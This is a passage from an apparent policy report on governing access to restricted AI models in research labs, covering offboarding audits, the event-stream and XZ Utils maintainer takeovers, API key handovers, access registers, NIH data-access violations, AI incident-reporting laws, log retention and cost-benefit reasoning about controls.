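A lab can easily forget to close the account of someone who has left, because an open account causes no trouble that would remind anyone. But ending all access on the last day can also be a mistake. A postdoc who leaves in June may get reviewers' comments in August and need the model to answer them. If the lab can only leave the old account open or refuse, a kind supervisor will leave it open. The provider should instead offer a short extension in the postdoc's own name, with the new employer on record.

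### Access left open after departure

Public auditors have mostly looked at ordinary office systems rather than AI accounts, but closing an account is much the same task in both. The FTC Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the FTC's Controls Over the Offboarding Process* (2025) examined 20 people who had left the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, in the year to September 2024. The agency was late closing five of 13 accounts with Westlaw, a legal research service, and one of three with PACER, which provides court records. The delays ran from 8 to 59 days after departure. The auditors found no security incident. They didn't choose the 20 people at random, so the proportions may not hold for the whole agency.

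All 20 files were still open, each with at least one unfinished task, because nobody was responsible for the whole process. In 10 of 12 cases, staff had marked the return of office keys as complete before they had the keys, because open tasks were distorting a count of current employees. A ticked checklist is therefore weak evidence that access has ended, and it is better to test whether the old login still works.

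Universities also have to manage access for people who often leave gradually. UT San Antonio's *Offboarding Audit* (2026) found that former employees could keep up to 16 kinds of network permission under an informal arrangement, and that five of these had no description. The university's plan for fixing this mentions a category called "Student (never expires)". Eight former employees also kept their door access because legal holds or other conditions on their computer accounts had stopped the automatic notice to the security office.

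People often keep their access after they leave, though few audits measure this in the same way. Auditors found weaknesses in managing user access at all ten public universities in New South Wales in 2025, according to IDM's *Legacy Systems Leave NSW Unis Open To Attack* (2026), but that finding covers current staff as well as leavers. The US tax agency listed 18,454 contractor staff as active in April 2023. The Washington Times (2024) reported that about 10% should have been marked as gone and that at least 13 people still had network access. Not everyone wrongly listed as active can still get in, but an outdated list makes it much harder to find the few who can.

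Devices also matter when a lab holds copies of a model or dataset. MeriTalk (2026) reports that in April 2026 the same tax agency had still not located 594 of the more than 32,000 devices assigned to people who had left the previous spring and summer. That is under 2%, but a provider can't remotely lock a missing laptop it doesn't control.

Even if institutions overlook only a modest share of departures, some former users will have access at any given time. In an invented example, a provider has 2,000 users who stay for three years on average, so about 667 leave each year. If institutions overlook one in five departures and take 60 days to notice, then 667 × 0.2 × 60/365, or about 22, former users still have working access on a typical day. Noticing within 30 days would halve that number.

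### A package given to a volunteer

Access can also pass to a newcomer nobody has checked. This happened in 2018 with event-stream, a small JavaScript package that programmers built into other software and downloaded about two million times a week. Its maintainer, who had written more than 450 packages, had lost interest in this one when a stranger using the name right9ctrl offered to help. *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022) dates the offer to between 5 August and 4 September.

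The maintainer accepted and gave right9ctrl full publishing rights on npm, the service that distributes these packages. npm required no one else's approval. On 9 September, after a few harmless improvements, right9ctrl made event-stream depend on a second package. A version of that package released on 5 October contained malicious code aimed at users of Copay, a Bitcoin wallet. Many projects installed small updates automatically and so received the malicious version.

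On 29 October a programmer reported an odd warning from another tool. On 20 November another user suspected an attack, and npm removed the package on 26 November, 52 days after the malicious release. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) confirms that the code had by then gone out in several versions of Copay. The original maintainer no longer had publishing rights, so he couldn't release a clean version and had to email npm.

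In *statement on event-stream compromise*, the maintainer, dominictarr (2018), explained that programmers had widely shared publishing rights since npm's early days, and that he got nothing for looking after a popular package. He wrote that the offer had seemed to come from "someone who was actually trying to help me". This is a fair defence, because millions of downloads depended on unpaid work that he no longer wanted to do, and abandoning the package would also have carried risks.

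npm's *The security risks of changing package owners* describes a remedy the company considered. A new owner would have to publish under a new major version number, which most projects don't install automatically, so users would have to accept the change. npm hesitated because it is hard to define when ownership has changed, and because an urgent security fix would look like a disruptive update. An AI provider has an easier task, since it can require approval of a new project lead without interrupting millions of other people.

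### Two years of useful work

XZ Utils is a compression tool found on almost all Linux systems, and for years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless first patch on 29 October 2021. From April to June 2022, other people, probably using fake names, emailed to complain about slow progress and press for a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project".

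By 30 December 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 they published their first release. The Intercept (2024) reported that a co-maintainer could add code without anyone's approval. On 23 February 2024, almost 28 months after the first patch, Jia Tan added a backdoor, a hidden way into computers running the software.

Errors caused by the backdoor appeared in Red Hat's versions of Linux on 4 March, but Jia Tan explained them away with a misleading fix. Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer working alone, discovered the backdoor, privately warned Linux distributors on 28 March and told the public the next day. The backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora and was probably close to entering the main versions of the biggest Linux systems, according to *What we know about the xz Utils backdoor* (2024).

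Collin had handed over only part of the project. Writing on his own page as Larhzu (2024), he explains that Jia Tan could reach only what was on GitHub, while he alone controlled the main website and his own store of the code. This gave him a safe place to rebuild from, but he still had to stop the project's shared email address from forwarding to Jia Tan and remove a web address that pointed to pages under Jia Tan's control. He published clean releases on 29 May, two months after the discovery. The Stack's *XZ Utils GitHub repository disabled as Linux maintainers assess blast radius* reports that a Debian contributor counted at least 750 contributions from Jia Tan, and people now had reason to doubt all of them.

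In April 2024 two software foundations, OpenSSF and OpenJS, published advice for other projects. Ginn and Arasaratnam (2024), in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering*, recommend reviewing the list of maintainers periodically, limiting who can publish, and having a second developer check changes, even those from a maintainer. They also warn about strangers who ask for control, vouch for one another and insist that the matter is urgent. OpenJS had just refused a similar request for control from people with little history on the project.

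The advice is sensible, but its authors concede that it won't stop a persistent attacker. It also assumes that a project has enough people. On XZ, the second person checking Jia Tan's work would have been Collin, who needed help because he had too little time.

### How far the comparison goes

Both cases involved the power to change software that other people run. A colleague who takes over a model login can only use the model, so the danger depends on what the model can do and how that colleague uses it. The attackers were strangers using invented names, whereas a supervisor has normally met a new postdoc. Both cases became famous because they went badly, so we can't tell from them how often handovers fail.

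Still, Collin and the event-stream maintainer treated a good working relationship as vetting, and a professor could easily make the same mistake. Jia Tan's patches showed an ability to write useful code, but not who Jia Tan was or why they wanted access. A professor who has supervised a student for two years knows much more about the student than Collin knew about Jia Tan. But the professor probably hasn't checked whether the student's affiliation will continue, or whether the approval for the model covers the student's next project. The professor's recommendation is a good reason for a provider to check the student quickly, but it shouldn't replace the check.

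### A procedure for each change

| Change | Who starts it | What to issue or close | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining | Project lead, before the person starts | A named account with an end date, and a key only if the work needs one | Identity, affiliation and task |
| Changing role | Old and new supervisors | Remove old permissions before adding new ones | Whether the approval covers the new task |
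| Leaving | The personnel office for staff; the lead for students and visitors | Accounts, any key the person could read, shared email and devices | Old logins and keys fail; no unapproved copies remain |
| Handing over a project | Outgoing lead, several weeks ahead | A new approval, new keys, and control of the account | The successor's identity and role, and a full list of jobs and copies |

One person at the institution should follow each case to the end, as the FTC has now agreed to arrange. That person can't rely on the payroll, because a visiting student may never appear on it.

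People often overlook changes of role because the person is still around. Canadian federal auditors want departments to revoke access when someone transfers as well as when they leave, according to openparliament.ca. For example, a student who moves from testing a restricted cyber model to a soil chemistry project is as trustworthy as before but no longer needs the model.

A handover needs the provider's approval, because the old approval depended partly on who was in charge. The provider can reuse its review of the project and check only the successor, which should take days rather than weeks. The institution should keep control of the account throughout so that it can reverse the handover if it has chosen the wrong successor, which the event-stream maintainer couldn't do.

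### When the lead moves to another university

Suppose a lead, a postdoc and a doctoral student use a restricted model through two API keys. All three have the first key on their laptops for running analyses. The lead created the second for an automated job that tests the model every night. The lead is moving to another university, and the postdoc will take over.

If the postdoc changes only the lead's password, the lead can't sign in with the old one, but both keys keep working because programs don't use the password. The lead takes a laptop with a working key on it to the new university. If a student there runs the old scripts, the former lab pays and the provider's records attribute the use to that lab. The provider also still lists the lead as the person in charge, so a security warning may go to an address that nobody reads.

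Removing the lead's account has different effects depending on the provider. Anthropic's keys stay active when a user is removed because they belong to the organisation, according to its *Admin API* documentation. OpenAI's *Project service accounts* says that a leaver's own keys stop working, but keys belonging to a service account, an identity for a program rather than a person, stay active. The lead could therefore still be able to use an Anthropic key after leaving, while a nightly job that runs on their own OpenAI key could fail. In *Rejected authorization due to no access to organization*, an OpenAI customer reports that a key failed because the colleague who had created it had left the company.

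On the day the lead leaves, the lab should do the following, in this order:

1. Get the provider's confirmation that the postdoc is the new lead. The postdoc should have applied weeks earlier, and without approval the work must pause.
2. Give the postdoc control of the account, its billing and its security alerts. Replace any recovery address or spare hardware key that belongs to the old lead.
3. Create a service account for the nightly job and give it a new key. Run the job once, check the result, and only then cancel the old key. OpenAI's *Manage service accounts with Terraform* recommends this order so that the job isn't interrupted.
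4. Give the postdoc and the student separate keys, and cancel the one that all three had.
5. Remove the lead from the project, the provider's account and the university's own identity system. If the university creates accounts automatically, the last part matters because the lead's account may otherwise come back, as Anthropic's *What happens to a user's data when they are removed* warns. Anthropic's automated tools also can't remove an administrator, so somebody may have to do it by hand.
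6. Collect the university's devices, and have the lead delete any copies that the agreement doesn't allow them to keep.
7. Try the old login and both old keys, confirm that all three fail, and update the access register.

The postdoc should check the next morning that the nightly job ran with its new key. A lab that has a list of its keys could probably finish everything except getting the provider's approval in an afternoon. Without such a list, the lab may not discover the nightly job until the job stops running.

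If the lead wants to keep working on the project from the new university, the provider should treat this as an ordinary request to add an outside collaborator.

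## Keeping records of who used the model

The handover in the last example ended with an update to the access register, which lists who may use what, for which purpose and until when, and who approved it. A lab mainly needs this list after a suspected leak, when somebody has to find out who could have used the model, who did use it, who approved their access and what left the system.

The register shows who could have used the model and who approved their access. An investigator also needs the audit log to find out who did use it. The log alone might show that key 7 sent 400 requests one night but not whose key it was, and the register alone might list a dozen people without showing which of them was working.

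An organization usually needs an additional record of downloads and copies to find out what left the system. UK Biobank could link the Xianyu listings to particular projects because it had recorded what it supplied to each one.

### A register with seven columns

A small lab can keep its register in a spreadsheet. These rows are invented:

| Account, key or copy | Person | Approved by | Purpose | Start | End | Closed |
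|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account 14 | A. Ruiz, postdoc | Provider | Leads enzyme project | 2 Feb 2026 | 31 Jan 2027 | |
| Account 21 | T. Berg, visiting student | Ruiz and the university | Finishing one experiment | 9 Nov 2026 | 11 Nov 2026 | 11 Nov 2026 |
| Key 7 | A. Ruiz | Provider | Nightly test job | 2 Feb 2026 | 31 Jan 2027 | |
| Dataset copy 2, lab server | L. Chen, data manager | Provider | Enzyme project | 1 Mar 2026 | 30 Sep 2026 | |

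In the last row, approval for the dataset ended in September, but nobody has recorded deleting the copy. The register needs separate columns for when access should end and when it did end, because investigators are often looking for the gap between them. The lab should also keep old rows, since questions after a leak are usually about past dates.

Large developers have begun to promise something similar for their own staff. Those that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for general-purpose AI, agree to keep a registry of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, and to check at least every six months who has permission to access those weights. A university lab has faster turnover, so it would do better to check at the start of each term.

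A register lists permissions, so a borrower won't be on it. Bryan Pesta, who shared the ABCD data with an unapproved person, is unlikely to have added that person's name. But comparing the register with the log can sometimes reveal a borrower. If account 21 is active on 20 November, nine days after Berg left, either nobody closed it or the register is wrong. A key in the log with no row in the register also needs explaining, as does a busy account whose owner is on holiday. A program could run this comparison every night, and a small lab could do it by hand once a month.

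### A harmful request from a shared key

Suppose a provider's filter flags a request for help with something dangerous. The log shows which key was used, and the lab admits that 12 people share it. The provider suspends the key for three days while it investigates. The table compares this lab with one where each person has a named key, assuming that everyone sends 200 requests a month.

| | One key for 12 people | A named key for each person |
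|---|---|---|
| People to question first | 12, and anyone they gave the key to | 1, and anyone who borrowed or stole the key |
| What the provider can cancel | The whole lab's access | One person's access |
| Work lost in three days | 36 person-days | 3 person-days |
| Past month's requests to read | 2,400 | 200 |

The last row matters for privacy. To look for a pattern behind the flagged request, the provider has to read 2,400 requests from the shared key, and at least 11 out of 12 of those probably came from people who did nothing wrong.

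The lab could limit the lost work by issuing 12 new keys the same afternoon. But one of those keys might go to the person who sent the request, so this approach is suitable only for a low-risk model.

A named key can also mislead an investigator, because it identifies the key's owner, who may have been asleep while a labmate used their unlocked computer. Investigators are more likely to overlook the weakness of this evidence when they have one name than when they have 12 suspects. The provider should therefore suspend the key first and ask questions before accusing anyone. The log can help if it records the network address and the program that sent the request.

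### Forty violations at NIH

AI model providers publish little about how often people misuse approved access, but the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has examined such misuse for human genomic data held by NIH. Its report *Human Genomic Data* (2025) covers 40 violations that NIH confirmed between July 2018 and May 2024.

Ten of the 40 cases were papers that failed to cite the NIH database, which GAO does not regard as a security matter. Of the other 30, seven involved research outside the approved request and seven were security breaches, such as a compromised server. Three cases each involved research that broke limits on later use, access by unapproved users, and data that still contained identifying details. The remaining seven varied, and included cases in which NIH's own systems let in unapproved users.

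NIH learned of these violations from its reviews of researchers' annual renewals and final reports, from researchers who reported themselves, and from whistleblowers. It checked whether researchers encrypted the data or restricted physical access to their servers only when it had reason to suspect an incident, which is why GAO warned about unreported violations.

NIH learned of thirty security violations in almost six years, a small number for a system that received about 47,200 requests for restricted data in fiscal year 2023 alone. McIntire's figure of 92,000 approvals since 2007 is hard to reconcile with this, so the two probably count requests differently, and any rate per request is rough. There may also have been violations that NIH didn't hear about. The total would be about 60 if it heard about half of them, and about 600 if it heard about one in twenty. Informal sharing is especially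 easy to miss because the lender and the borrower are both content, and a borrower who publishes nothing leaves little for a reviewer to notice.

The count may also be low partly because researchers mostly followed the rules. They have to renew their access every year, and NIH's committees check whether they have kept to the approved project. Some researchers did report themselves. NIH imposed penalties in only eight cases and often imposed none on those who quickly fixed the problem, so an honest researcher had little reason to hide a mistake. A colleague at a good university can also apply for their own access to the data, and many presumably do.

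NIH could find out more with random audits. Suppose it thoroughly inspected 300 randomly chosen projects and found no violations. If 1% of all projects had a violation, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so NIH could be fairly confident that the true rate was below 1%. This works only for violations that an inspector can see. Inspectors can easily check whether a server is encrypted, but they would struggle to find out whether someone emailed a file to a friend two years ago.

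The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), another US health agency, had found no security incidents in its genomic research by September 2024. CDC staff visit the research sites for one study at least every two years and review data security, but for another study they rely on researchers to report themselves. The lack of incidents is therefore mildly reassuring about the first study, but it is almost no evidence that the second is secure.

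NIH already monitored the use of one large collection more closely. This was the data from the All of Us programme, which aims to enrol at least a million Americans. Researchers have to analyse the data on the programme's cloud platform. The programme carries out random audits, and the platform sends an alert when an unauthorised person accesses data from outside the United States or someone moves a large amount of it. These alerts would probably miss a labmate in the same building who reads a few records under a colleague's name.

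In September 2025 NIH ordered all its controlled-access repositories to log and audit use and to verify the identity of researchers and institutions. The requirements took full effect on 25 February 2026. GAO now regards its recommendation to NIH as implemented, though a similar one to CDC remains open. If NIH reports more violations in the next few years, it will most likely be because NIH has started looking for them.

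### Transfer records for dangerous microbes

Laboratories that exchange dangerous microbes have kept stricter records for decades because of an order placed in May 1995. Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with links to white supremacists, falsely claimed to run a suitable laboratory and bought three vials of plague bacteria by post from the American Type Culture Collection, a nonprofit supplier in Maryland. The supplier became suspicious when he phoned to complain about slow delivery. Owning plague bacteria was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud.

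Congress passed a law in 1996 that led to federal rules on transferring certain dangerous microbes. At first the rules covered laboratories that sent or received the microbes, but not those that only held them. When somebody mailed anthrax spores in 2001, the government had no complete list of the laboratories that held the bacteria. In 2002 Congress extended the registration requirement to everyone who possessed the listed microbes.

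Under the current rules, a laboratory can't send a listed microbe to another laboratory until a federal agency approves the transfer, and both laboratories must already be registered for that microbe. The sender and the recipient each complete part of the same form. The recipient has two business days to report that the package arrived, and must report immediately if it is damaged or more than 48 hours late. The approval expires after 30 days. Laboratories must also record certain handovers between their own staff, including who gave what to whom and when.

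Much of this would work for copies of model weights. The provider would approve a named recipient before any copy was sent. The sender would record which marked copy went out, and the recipient would confirm within two days that it had arrived and where it was stored. If the recipient didn't confirm, someone would ask why. An auditor could then compare the two sides' records. The gap in the 1996 rules matters here too, because a provider that records only new transfers will have no record of copies it sent earlier.

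The comparison with microbes is limited because a laboratory can destroy a vial in front of a witness, but nobody can prove that a file has no other copies. Microbes also multiply, so even for plague, the form records a handover but can't establish how much of the bacterium exists. Both systems depend on people who intend to follow the rules.

Requiring both sides to sign would be useful for logins. When a professor asks to add a student, the student would also confirm their own name and accept the rules before getting an account, which takes a few minutes. US law requires federal approval and background checks for people who handle listed microbes, but these would be excessive for almost any hosted model. Strict rules have also led some microbiology laboratories to destroy old collections rather than register them.

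### What the law requires in December 2026

The most relevant rules on incidents at AI developers come from California, New York and the EU. *California SB 53* (2025) is the AGORA database's copy of California's law on advanced AI. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses nearly the same definitions (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*) but sets a shorter deadline (New York State Senate, *Section 1422*, 2026). The EU combines binding duties in its AI Act with a voluntary code of practice.

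| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Act in force; code voluntary |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | The same | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| When unauthorised access counts | Access to weights that results in death or injury | The same | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights |
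| Time to report it | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days under the code |

In both states, a developer must tell the authorities within 24 hours about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers must also report some incidents that don't involve access to weights, such as a catastrophe that a model materially contributed to. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one of a few listed causes, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon.

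The states' rule on unauthorised access applies only to access to a model's weights, and only once somebody has been hurt, by which time a report is much less useful. It doesn't cover a person who uses a borrowed login, because they never touch the weights. The contractors who reached Mythos Preview in April took no weights and, as far as anyone knows, harmed nobody, so California's law would apparently not have required a report. Under the EU code, the requirement would depend on whether the regulator considered the breach serious.

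California and New York also require the largest developers (over $500 million in annual revenue) to publish how they secure unreleased model weights against transfer by insiders or outsiders. New York can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California can fine them up to $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a unit in November to enforce the RAISE Act and that large developers can already register. Illinois has also passed a law on incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

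These state laws may not last. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would override state AI laws and create a federal duty of care for AI companies.

In the EU, providers of the riskiest general-purpose models must report serious incidents and adequately protect the models. *Recital 115* of the EU AI Act, which explains the purpose of these duties, mentions accidental leaks and unauthorised access as well as theft. Providers may show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice or by other means. Those that follow the code keep their records of serious incidents for at least five years. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information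 on 24 August.

None of these rules requires a research group that shares a login to report it. They apply to the companies that develop the models, and no ordinary university lab trains a model with 10^26 operations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the bill behind the current New York law, also exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI models. The European Commission's code does call for developers to restrict account sharing, but as part of securing their own networks. That could affect a contractor who works inside the developer's systems, but not a professor who lends a student an account.

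The group's contract with the provider may still require it to report the borrowing within 24 hours, and data-protection law may also require a report if the borrower saw patients' records. If the borrower did something catastrophic, the developer would have to report it and would urgently want the lab's register. It seems right to leave ordinary borrowing to contracts, because a legal duty to report every shared login would overwhelm regulators with reports of harmless cases.

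### Who may read the logs

A log of a researcher's requests can contain unpublished ideas, patients' details or a flaw that a company has not yet fixed. It can also show that the researcher is studying a sensitive subject, such as how extremists recruit. Researchers who expect others to read their requests may avoid asking legitimate questions or switch to a model that keeps no records.

Providers can't always control who sees a log once it exists. In May 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. The order didn't cover customers with a zero-retention agreement, under which the provider stores no prompts or answers. Some customers pay for such agreements to avoid this risk, and banks and hospitals may have no other lawful or acceptable way to use the model.

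Independent evaluators have a special reason to object to logs, because a developer that reads their questions could train its model to do well on them, and the test would show very little. Developers that follow the European Commission's code may not store or analyse what outside evaluators send or receive without the evaluators' express permission. But evaluators ask some of the most alarming questions, often with the safeguards off, so a stranger using an evaluator's account would be unusually hard to notice. The evaluator could keep the full log and let the developer see only which accounts were used, when, and how much.

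Most investigations can start with that kind of limited record. It can show that an account was active after its owner left, or that a key normally used for 200 requests a month was suddenly used for 20,000. But it can't show that someone with approval for security work was building a website, as the people who reached Mythos Preview reportedly did. To notice that, a provider needs the text of the requests, or a program that checks each request as it arrives and keeps only the result.

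How long to keep records depends on how long leaks take to be discovered. The exposed xAI key and the malicious event-stream code each lasted more than seven weeks, so a provider that deleted everything after 30 days would have lost the earliest records of both incidents. NIH's reviews are annual, so a violation there could easily be a year old before anybody asked about it. But keeping the full text of every request for a year would expose much more if somebody stole the log.

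A provider can combine the following options:

| What to keep | For how long | Who may look | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account, time, model and amount of use | One year | The provider's security staff | Every restricted model |
| Text of flagged requests | 90 days, or until an investigation ends | Two trained reviewers | Models with some dangerous capabilities |
| Text of all requests | 30 days | Two reviewers, who first record a reason | The most dangerous models |
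| Text of all requests, held by the customer | At least 90 days | The customer, and the provider if it has a specific suspicion | Confidential work and independent testing |

These periods are judgements, and a provider should adjust them if its own leaks surface earlier or later than expected. Letting the customer hold the text protects confidential work, but a dishonest customer could alter or delete it. The provider can reduce this risk by keeping a digital fingerprint of each day's log, which is a short code calculated from the contents. An altered log will no longer match its code, and if the customer deletes a log, the provider will at least know that it is missing.

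Deciding who may read the logs deserves as much care as deciding how long to keep them. A supervisor should not be able to browse a student's requests, and sales staff at the provider should not see a customer's research. Requiring two people to open a log makes casual reading harder, and the system should record each time they open one. The provider should then tell the researcher what it read and why, unless that would compromise an investigation. The register needs less protection because it contains only names, dates and purposes, but a list of everyone with access to a dangerous model would still be useful to a thief. A lab should let members see their own entries and give the full list only to the people who maintain it.

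## Matching controls to risk in three worked cases

Keeping a register takes little work, but a provider can also require identity checks, hardware keys, output checks and inspections. A control is proportionate if the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the work, delay and exclusion it causes, and no lighter control would work nearly as well.

The comparison with lighter controls matters because almost any control looks worthwhile compared with doing nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider expects informal sharing to cause $50,000 of harm a year. Named accounts would prevent 80% of it and cost $500 in staff time. Adding a monthly interview with every user would raise that to 85% and bring the total cost to $5,000. Together, the two controls would prevent $42,500 of harm for $5,000, but the provider should leave out the interviews because they add only $2,500 of protection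 for $4,500.

Nobody has figures this exact, and people tend to count only the harms and delays that affect them. For example, a provider may save its own staff some trouble by making an applicant wait six weeks for an answer. A professor who lends a login to save an afternoon likewise leaves most of the risk to other people.

### What controls have cost

UK Biobank estimates that checking by hand what leaves its platform would take more than 80 full-time staff, which is one of the few published estimates of what a control costs. Assuming each costs £50,000 a year, the total would be about £4 million a year, or about £800 for each active researcher. That may be worth paying to protect half a million people's health records, but the checking software UK Biobank was already planning to buy should do nearly as well for less.

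Closing the platform after the Xianyu listings probably disrupted researchers' work much more. UK Biobank notified 28,582 researchers, though many presumably weren't using the platform at the time. The platform had nearly 5,000 active users a month, so the first six months of closure amount to almost 30,000 user-months. Support requests are a poor measure of the lost work. UK Biobank had received only 97 about the incident by 7 May, compared with 1,182 on ordinary matters, but complaining couldn't reopen the platform, and researchers were expecting it back within weeks.

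UK Biobank waived storage charges during the closure and didn't charge for the analyses it had cut off. In *Re-opening the UKB-RAP*, it also apologised and extended both projects and computing credits by six months. An extension helps a long project much more than it helps a student whose thesis was due in June.

A lighter control might have worked nearly as well. In mid-September a researcher commented on the reopening notice from Collins, asking whether people could at least keep analysing data without exporting results. If UK Biobank could have offered this in May, it would have stopped further exports with far less disruption to research. It may not have been able to, because the government had asked for the suspension and blocking downloads across thousands of workspaces takes engineering work.

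Published approval times for controlled-access data are often long. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing*, a 2014 survey, covered 80 people who had used dbGaP, NIH's database of genetic studies. Thirty got their first data in under three months, and another 30 in three to four months. People who applied again waited about as long as the first time.

In 2019, *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* reported that straightforward requests took two to three months on average and difficult ones up to six. Some of this delay came from the applicants' side. The University of California, Santa Cruz, required several levels of internal review, including one by its lawyers. A request to a Canadian partner took over six months and needed approval from Canada's finance ministry.

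Other schemes are faster. Dementias Platform UK gives researchers access to data from dozens of long-running health studies. According to *The Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal* (2020), the studies' committees took a median of 28 days to decide and a mean of 40, so a minority of applicants waited much longer. Applicants typically got access within 24 hours of completing the agreement if the data were already on the portal. A 2025 leukaemia study, *Role of stem-like cells in chemotherapy resistance and relapse*, gives 10 working days as the expected time for an answer, though this is a target rather than a measurement.

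The form is a small part of the burden. According to *Obtaining and managing data sets for individual participant data meta-analysis*, submitting a request to one service for clinical trial data took 30 to 60 minutes, after applicants had prepared a study protocol and other documents. Shortening the form would do little to help an applicant who then waits three months.

Providers could save more time by changing how they decide on requests. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, a survey of data access committee members, found that 37% of committees need all their members to process a request, and that 71% of members didn't have this work in their job description. A committee could shorten the wait without dropping any check by letting two members decide routine requests and giving them paid time to do it.

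### Whether delay leads people to borrow access

No published study appears to have examined whether slow approval makes researchers borrow access to AI models or controlled-access data. The closest evidence comes from hospitals, where staff share logins to patients' records.

Hassidim, Korach and colleagues surveyed 299 medical staff and students in Israel, mostly during 2014, for *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records*. They found that 220 of them (74%) had received a colleague's password at least once. Among students, 77% said one reason was that they needed the system for their duties but had no account, compared with 28% of working staff. The figure was 83% for interns and 10% for nurses, whose duties are easier to define in advance. Hassidim and colleagues blame a strict and lengthy registration process in hospitals where students can change departments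 every week.

About 2,500 people saw the invitation and only 300 began the survey, so the 74% may be far from the true rate. Some people without an account may also not have been waiting for one. Of the 66 nurses, 38 had received a colleague's password even though few of them lacked an account, so quick registration would not end borrowing.

Other hospital studies are similarly mixed. More than half of the Spanish medical students in *The role of undergraduate medical students training in respect for patient confidentiality* had used a health professional's password despite restrictions on access. In *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, most interviewees denied sharing logins, and those who explained why it happens mentioned a lack of time or free computers. *Patient Portals Fail to Collect Structured Information About Who Else is Involved* describes patients and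 relatives who bypassed the official way of giving a relative access because it was too limited or too much work.

Slow approval therefore plausibly causes some borrowing in research, but nobody can say how much. Most researchers can wait a few days for a password, unlike a doctor with a patient in front of them. A provider could measure the effect by speeding up approvals for a randomly chosen half of its labs and comparing how many shared accounts it later finds in each half.

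Hassidim and colleagues propose that hospital systems let any user take one urgent action with full permissions, while alerting a senior doctor or security officer. A provider can adapt this into a quick way to add a colleague. The newcomer gets limited access under their own name, and someone responsible hears about it immediately.

### An amnesty for reporting one's own lapse

A fast route doesn't help someone who lent a login last month and now regrets it. The sample clause for adding a colleague protects people who report honest mistakes, but most people who lend a login do it on purpose, as a favour. Under an amnesty, the provider would also promise not to punish a first loan to a colleague, even a deliberate one, if the lender reports it before anyone asks.

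The argument for an amnesty is that the lender often has information nobody else will volunteer. Suppose a lender would lose access for 180 days if caught and thinks there is a 5% chance of that. The expected penalty for staying silent is then nine days. If the provider imposes a two-week suspension on people who own up, the lender does better by saying nothing. A modest reduction in the penalty is therefore not enough when detection is unlikely. Hassidim and colleagues point out that a hospital employee can be liable for failing to report an incident as well as for the incident itself, so someone who hesitates for a week has even more reason to stay silent.

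The objection to an amnesty is that it removes the penalty for the first loan, so some people would lend a login, get their work done and then confess. It is also unfair to the student who waited a month for approval. When someone has borrowed access to health records, the people in those records may feel that the provider had no right to forgive anyone on their behalf.

UK Biobank takes the stricter approach to researchers who post participants' data along with their code. Collins warns that it will penalise them, and his notice makes no exception for accidents. This should make people check their files before posting. But a researcher who notices the mistake afterwards has a reason to delete the file quietly. If they do, UK Biobank won't know to look for copies.

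For logins, a narrow amnesty is probably worth having. It should cover one loan per person and exclude anyone who sold access or knew of harmful use. The provider would still close the borrowed login, question the borrower and make any report the law requires. It could also offer a one-month amnesty when it opens a fast route, so that existing borrowers can move to their own accounts. It is uncertain how many people would come forward, and a provider should publish the number.

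### A university group with an API grant

A professor and five students have $1,000 of credit for a model that anyone can pay to use. The main thing to protect is the credit.

If there is a 5% chance each year that someone wastes the entire grant, the expected loss is $50 a year. Checking six people's identity documents at half an hour each would take three hours, or $150 at $50 an hour. Even perfect checks would cost three times what they saved, so the group should leave them out. A spending limit takes a few minutes to set and does more good. With a limit of $200 a month, a thief or a faulty script can use at most a fifth of the grant in any one month.

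Once the provider has confirmed who may use the credit, adding a student means creating a key and writing one line in the register, which takes about five minutes. A student who has passed on a key tells the professor, who replaces it without punishing the student. The professor tells the provider if its terms require this or if somebody misused the key.

The controls are too weak if the credit runs out and nobody can tell which person or program spent it, and too burdensome if students start paying for their own accounts to avoid asking for a key. The project would also need stronger controls if it began sending patients' records to the model, because a borrowed key could then put those records at risk as well as the credit.

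The group needs:

- a separate key for each person and each automated job
- a monthly spending limit, with a warning at half that amount
- a one-page register, which the professor checks each term
- usage totals for each key until the grant ends

### A 200-person firm in a restricted cyber preview

A security firm has access to a model that can write working exploits. It could give access to all 200 employees or only to the 40 who test clients' systems most often. The hours below are illustrative, and the last row reuses the invented 0.1% monthly chance that any one person shares access.

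| | Admit 200 people | Admit 40 people |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting, 30 minutes each | 100 hours | 20 hours |
| Quarterly reviews, five minutes each | 67 hours a year | 13 hours a year |
| First-year total | 167 hours | 33 hours |
| Chance of at least one case of sharing in a month | 18% | 4% |

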